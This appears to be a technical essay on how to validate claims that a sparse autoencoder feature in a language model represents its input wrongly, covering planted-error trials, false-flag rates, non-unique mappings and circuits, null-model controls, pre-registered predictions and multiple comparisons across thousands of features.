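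An investigator can use the resulting set to evaluate an SAE. They first replace the vector for "the recipient is Mary" with the one for "the recipient is Susan" and measure how often the model's answer changes, then try the same edit with SAE features. If the SAE edit changes the answer much less often, the SAE hasn't isolated the recipient. The set can also suggest model errors. If the state for a sentence about Mary is closer to the vector for John as recipient, the model may have confused the two.

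The method is partly circular, because the investigator chooses the attributes. Suppose GPT-2 represents "the name that appears only once" rather than "the recipient". In sentences like the one above, these are always the same name, so the vectors would be the same and every edit would work even though the description was wrong. Testing the vectors on sentences in which the recipient's name appears twice would expose this mistake, but there may be others that nobody thinks to test for. An SAE could also lose points for containing a real feature the investigator hadn't thought of.

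### From trials to an error rate

A trial needs harmless cases as well as planted errors, and the harmless ones should look suspicious. One person prepares the cases and another applies the procedure without knowing which cases contain errors. In this invented example, every case includes a feature that fires on input that doesn't match its label.

| What is really going on | Cases | Called a model error | Called harmless | Undecided |
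|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misrepresents the input and uses it | 40 | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| The SAE merges two concepts | 40 | 5 | 31 | 4 |
| The label is too narrow | 40 | 2 | 33 | 5 |
| The reference standard is wrong | 40 | 1 | 34 | 5 |
| The activation is inert | 40 | 0 | 38 | 2 |

The procedure correctly flags 28 of the 40 planted errors (70%) and wrongly flags 8 of the 160 harmless cases (5%). Of the 36 cases it flags, 28 are errors (78%).

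That last figure would be misleading in practice, because a fifth of the cases in this trial are real errors. If only 20 of 1,000 surprising activations in a large model were real errors, the procedure would find 14 of them and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. The trial had just 160 harmless cases, so the true rate of false flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9.5%, which would put the share of correct flags between 36% and 13%.

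The overall rate of false accusations also depends on the mix of harmless cases. Merged concepts led to a false accusation 12.5% of the time, so the overall rate would be much higher than 5% for an SAE that merges many concepts. Investigators should therefore publish the whole table.

Researchers who test the procedure on planted faults should also report how large each fault was. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) does this for flaws planted in models that predict patients' outcomes. In one set of ten flaws, the language model found nine in all three of its runs and always missed the one that changed the affected predictions least. The average detection rate of 90% would not, on its own, show that every miss was of the smallest flaw.

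### What may not carry over to large models

A procedure that fails in these simple settings is unlikely to work on a large language model, but success is weaker evidence that it will. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower bound for this reason. They assume that every feature is a straight direction, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated.

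Results may not carry over between models that do the same task. Beckmann and colleagues examined a second route model with the same architecture but trained on routes close to the shortest path. They could reliably identify the taxi's position at only 17% of intersections, compared with 99.6% in the model trained on random routes. If the second model's states seldom distinguish intersections, it makes little sense to say that the model represented the wrong one.

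Retrained networks like those in InterpBench are unusually easy to repair because their training penalises contributions from outside the intended circuit. This discourages the backup pathways that can hide the effect of an ablation in a language model. The concepts in these trials are also unusually precise. It is clear whether a taxi is at an intersection, but annotators may disagree about whether a sentence involves a river. The trials therefore probably underestimate how often the reference standard is wrong.

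A trial closer to real use would plant errors in the large model itself. For example, someone could add a direction for rivers at an early layer while the model reads 40 sentences about loans, and mix these runs with 160 harmless surprises from the same model. The investigator would then apply the procedure at a later layer. The added signal should stay within the range real sentences about rivers produce, since an unnaturally strong one would be easier to detect than the model's own errors.

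## Whether a verdict about a feature can be validated at all

Someone who plants an error in a model knows what went wrong, but nobody has that knowledge about an ordinary wrong answer. A sceptic can argue that there is no fact about whether a feature was wrong, because a network has no single true description. Several recent results support this view.

### Any algorithm fits if the mapping is free

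To test whether a network follows an algorithm, such as the equality circuit described earlier, researchers choose a mapping between its hidden states and the algorithm's variables. They then give one variable the value it has on another input, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two outputs agree. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some mapping always gives perfect agreement, provided that the mapping can be any one-to-one relabelling of each layer's states and that five assumptions hold:

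- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless. Texts meet this condition.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task, and so does the algorithm.

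The proof constructs the mapping roughly as follows.

1. Give every state that occurs a new set of coordinates, chosen so that any one coordinate is enough to identify the state. A lookup table can then read each of the algorithm's variables from a coordinate of its own.
2. Changing a variable now means replacing one coordinate with its value from another input. This produces a combination that never occurs naturally, so the mapping can assign it to any unused hidden state. Choose one from which the network gives the output that the algorithm would give.
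3. Such a state is always available. Each output has a continuous region of states that lead to it, and the states already in use form only a list, which can't fill a region.

This creates a problem for claims about errors. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". It may have represented the subject as plural and chosen the matching verb. Or it may have represented the subject correctly as singular, but its last step matched the verb to the nearest noun, which was plural. Both algorithms can reproduce all the model's outputs, including its mistakes, so the theorem applies to both if we define the task as producing those outputs.

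The two accounts use different mappings, so "set the subject to singular" means a different edit to the hidden state in each. Their predictions about what would happen therefore only seem to conflict, and both come true. If mappings are unrestricted, we can't use interventions to determine whether the model misrepresented the subject or misused a correct representation.

A mapping can be hard to find even when one exists. On the equality task, agreement for one of Sutter and colleagues' three algorithms stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping they tried, which they attribute to the mappings' limited capacity. But when they trained flexible non-linear mappings on Pythia language models, for a task about who receives an object in a sentence, they reached 100% agreement even for models with random weights. Those models can't do the task at all, so the mapping must have supplied the ability.

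### Many explanations of one small network

Many explanations can fit a network, even when it computes a simple function. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible part of the network, or circuit, by itself. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit as a series of logic gates. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network, including at least one for each.

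As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons available for each gate. These networks are tiny and their tasks are simple, so the numbers may not carry over to language models, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask for evidence before anyone assumes that the problem disappears with size.

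Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two nodes, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one with only B. They are equally simple, and both are incomplete. If X is 0 and someone sets B to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only A predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the result of every such intervention. Intervening on the nodes settles the question here, but in a large network nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

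Explanations can disagree without affecting a verdict about an error. Two explanations may locate "the faces match" in different neurons, yet both imply that its value was wrong for a particular pair. An investigator who finds several explanations that fit should check what each implies about the disputed state. If all of them imply an error, the verdict doesn't depend on choosing between them, but if only some do, the investigator should report the disagreement instead of picking one.

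### No unique set of features

The features also depend on the investigator's choices. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured whether this improved its reconstruction of the model's states. Some features improved it by adding information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already represented. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size.

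Larger SAEs are more complete, but their features aren't always basic units. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE might learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one for a blue square, because the penalty on activation favours using fewer features.

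To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the first SAE's features may also contain something the parts don't capture.

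The choice of SAE can therefore determine whether there is an error to explain. For example, the "Einstein" feature might fire on a text about Max Planck, another German physicist, which would be an error according to the feature's label. In a smaller SAE, features for scientists and for Germany might fire on the same text, and both would be correct, even though the model's state is identical. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. An investigator who claims an error should also check whether it still appears in the other sizes.

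### Findings from networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible findings from networks with random weights, as the earlier studies of SAE labels showed.

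The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on systems that lack the supposed mechanism. If T is the score on the real model and B is the number of comparison runs, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{null} \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

Here $T_{null}$ is the score in a comparison run. A small p means a score this high would be unusual without the mechanism. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1).

In one test, linear probes on the language model BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive far better than chance at every layer. To measure what training added, the test compared them with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. The probes on the trained model did not do significantly better at any layer. For parts of speech, they did significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the input vectors,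 and even random layers pass it on.

For a claim about a feature, the random-feature controls described earlier can serve as the comparison runs. Suppose ablating the disputed feature repairs 30 of 50 wrong answers, and 3 of 100 random features repair at least as many. Then p = 4/101, or about 0.04. The investigator should also give the uncertainty in the 60% repair rate, which could plausibly be between 46% and 72%.

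A low p-value is evidence against the stated alternative, in this case that any active feature would have done as well, but it doesn't refute the sceptic because other explanations of the result may remain. The paper separates random error, which more data reduces, from two problems that more data doesn't solve. Several explanations may fit equally well, or researchers may measure one thing and make a claim about another, as in the Bible-verse study.

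### Restricting the mappings

The most direct reply to the theorem is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones, which rules out the lookup tables used in the proof. Most claims about features already meet this restriction, since an SAE feature or a linear probe reads one direction in the state. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, agreement under linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, while agreement under the most flexible mapping was almost perfect throughout.

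However, a linear mapping can miss information stored non-linearly, and an investigator might then wrongly conclude that the model lacked it. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that has been shown to store a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers have found such storage in small networks trained on sequences. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results but admit that they can't formally justify doing so. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear mappings may compute something that the model doesn't.

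This reply rules out the theorem's construction but doesn't affect the other results. Méloux and colleagues counted only simple circuit interpretations, in which ranges of a single neuron's activation stand for 0 or 1, and still found hundreds per circuit.

### Preferring descriptions that predict

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are even willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping fits, since the mapping lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that not every such description explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to build the mapping.

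This is a strong reply to the lookup table objection, because there is no reason to expect a lookup table to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names, agreement was low. The mappings did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in more than exact wording.

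The sceptic could build a new mapping after each failure and fit the results again, so there is good reason to require predictions before the results are known. A harder objection is that two descriptions can make the same predictions while only one of them treats some activations as errors. If a feature usually follows the subject's grammatical number but sometimes unpredictably fails to, we can call it either a representation that is sometimes wrong or a noisy signal, and testing it on new sentences will not support one description over the other.

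### Settling for a verdict relative to a standard

The remaining option is to claim only that the feature was wrong by a stated standard, for a stated purpose, and not that it was an error in itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a similar view of explanations. Researchers are free to choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its mistakes. Once they have chosen, how well each candidate explanation does is objective, although several may tie.

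An investigator who chooses the standard afterwards can get any verdict they want, as a sceptic will object. Writing the standard down beforehand prevents this, because the investigator can then turn out to be wrong about the disputed sentence. The investigator also can't single out one explanation by asking fewer questions. An explanation that answers every question correctly still does so when a few are removed, so removing questions can't reduce the number of explanations that fit.

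This reply works, but it concedes part of the sceptic's case. Two people can reach opposite verdicts on the same activation without either being mistaken about the model, like the editor and the psychologist in the earlier example.

### What an experiment can settle

The claims that make up an accusation against a feature therefore differ in how far evidence can support them.

| Claim | What would refute it | What the investigator has to state |
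|---|---|---|
| The feature fired on this input | The recomputed activation is below the threshold | The SAE and the threshold |
| The output depended on the firing | Changing the activation leaves the output practically the same | The replacement value and the output measured |
| The repair generalises | On unseen inputs, it does no better than the controls or breaks as many answers as it corrects | The range of inputs |
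| The firing was wrong | The text meets the standard's condition after all | The standard |

All four involve choices, but two people who choose different standards can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the firing was wrong, because they disagree about what the feature should represent. Different replacement values may also give different results, but these don't conflict, because they answer different questions. Experiments can inform the choice of standard by showing what the feature usually tracks and how the model uses it, but they can't settle it.

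### Writing the verdict down first

An investigator can test as much of a verdict as possible by writing down its predictions and the best rival account, then running inputs that were not used to form either account. For example, the verdict might be that the "rivers" feature represents rivers but sometimes activates by mistake on sentences about borrowing money, and that these mistakes make the model more likely to talk about water. The rival account might be that the feature represents the word "bank" in any sense.

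| Test on unseen sentences | The verdict predicts | The rival predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sentences about borrowing that end in "bank" | Fires on about 10% | Fires on about 95% |
| 200 sentences about fishing that end in "shore" | Fires on at least 80% | Fires on at most 10% |
| Lowering the feature where it fired on a borrowing sentence | The model usually becomes more likely to mention money | The model usually becomes less likely to mention money |

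The third test determines how many sentences the first one needs. If the verdict is right, 1,000 borrowing sentences should give about 100 misfires to repair, while 100 sentences would give only about ten.

Before the run, the investigator fixes the SAE, the threshold, the replacement value and the method of scoring continuations. A colleague who hasn't seen the earlier results chooses the sentences, including some on topics and in styles that the investigator never used. The investigator should also specify in advance which results would count against both accounts. If the feature fires on half of the borrowing sentences, for example, neither account is good enough, and any revised account must be tested on new sentences.

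Exact predictions make even a few sentences informative. If the feature doesn't activate on one borrowing sentence, and that result had a probability of 90% under the verdict and 5% under the rival, it favours the verdict by 18 to 1. Several similar sentences shouldn't count as independent evidence, though, because the feature may respond to them all in the same way.

If the verdict's three predictions all hold, the investigator has good evidence that the feature usually tracks rivers, that it sometimes fires when a text is about a lender, and that these firings distort the model's continuation. Calling them errors still depends on the standard that the feature should fire only for rivers, but evidence from unseen text and from how the model uses the feature now supports that standard.

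### Screening 10,000 features

A test that is reliable for one feature can be misleading when applied to thousands. Suppose an investigator screens 10,000 features for misrepresentation with a test that has a 1% false-alarm rate. Even if none of the features misrepresents anything, the test will flag about 100 of them. Each flagged feature may look like a convincing case by itself, because the test would seldom flag that particular feature by chance.

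Suppose 50 of the features misrepresent something and the test detects 80% of them. It flags 40 real cases and about 100 false ones, so only 29% of its flags are correct.

Even a paper that reports on a single feature can involve many comparisons. An investigator who tries 500 features with five thresholds and four replacement values has made 10,000 comparisons and should report all of them.

One remedy is to require p to be at most 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, which keeps the chance of even one false accusation below 5%. By the formula above, this takes at least 199,999 comparison runs per feature, which is seldom practical. A less strict remedy is to limit the expected share of false accusations among the flagged features, as the knockoff method does for features that predict a film review's rating.

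It is often easier to test the flagged features again on fresh inputs. In the example with 50 real cases, a second test with the same error rates would keep 32 of the 40 real cases and about one of the 100 false ones, so 97% of the remaining flags would be correct.

This calculation assumes that the false alarms were due to chance, but a label that is too narrow will make a feature look wrong on fresh inputs too. If 20 of the 100 false alarms always recur for reasons like this, the second test leaves 32 real cases and about 21 false ones, so only about 60% of the error verdicts are correct. More data won't remove these false alarms, so each feature still flagged after the second test needs the checks on its SAE, its label and the reference standard.
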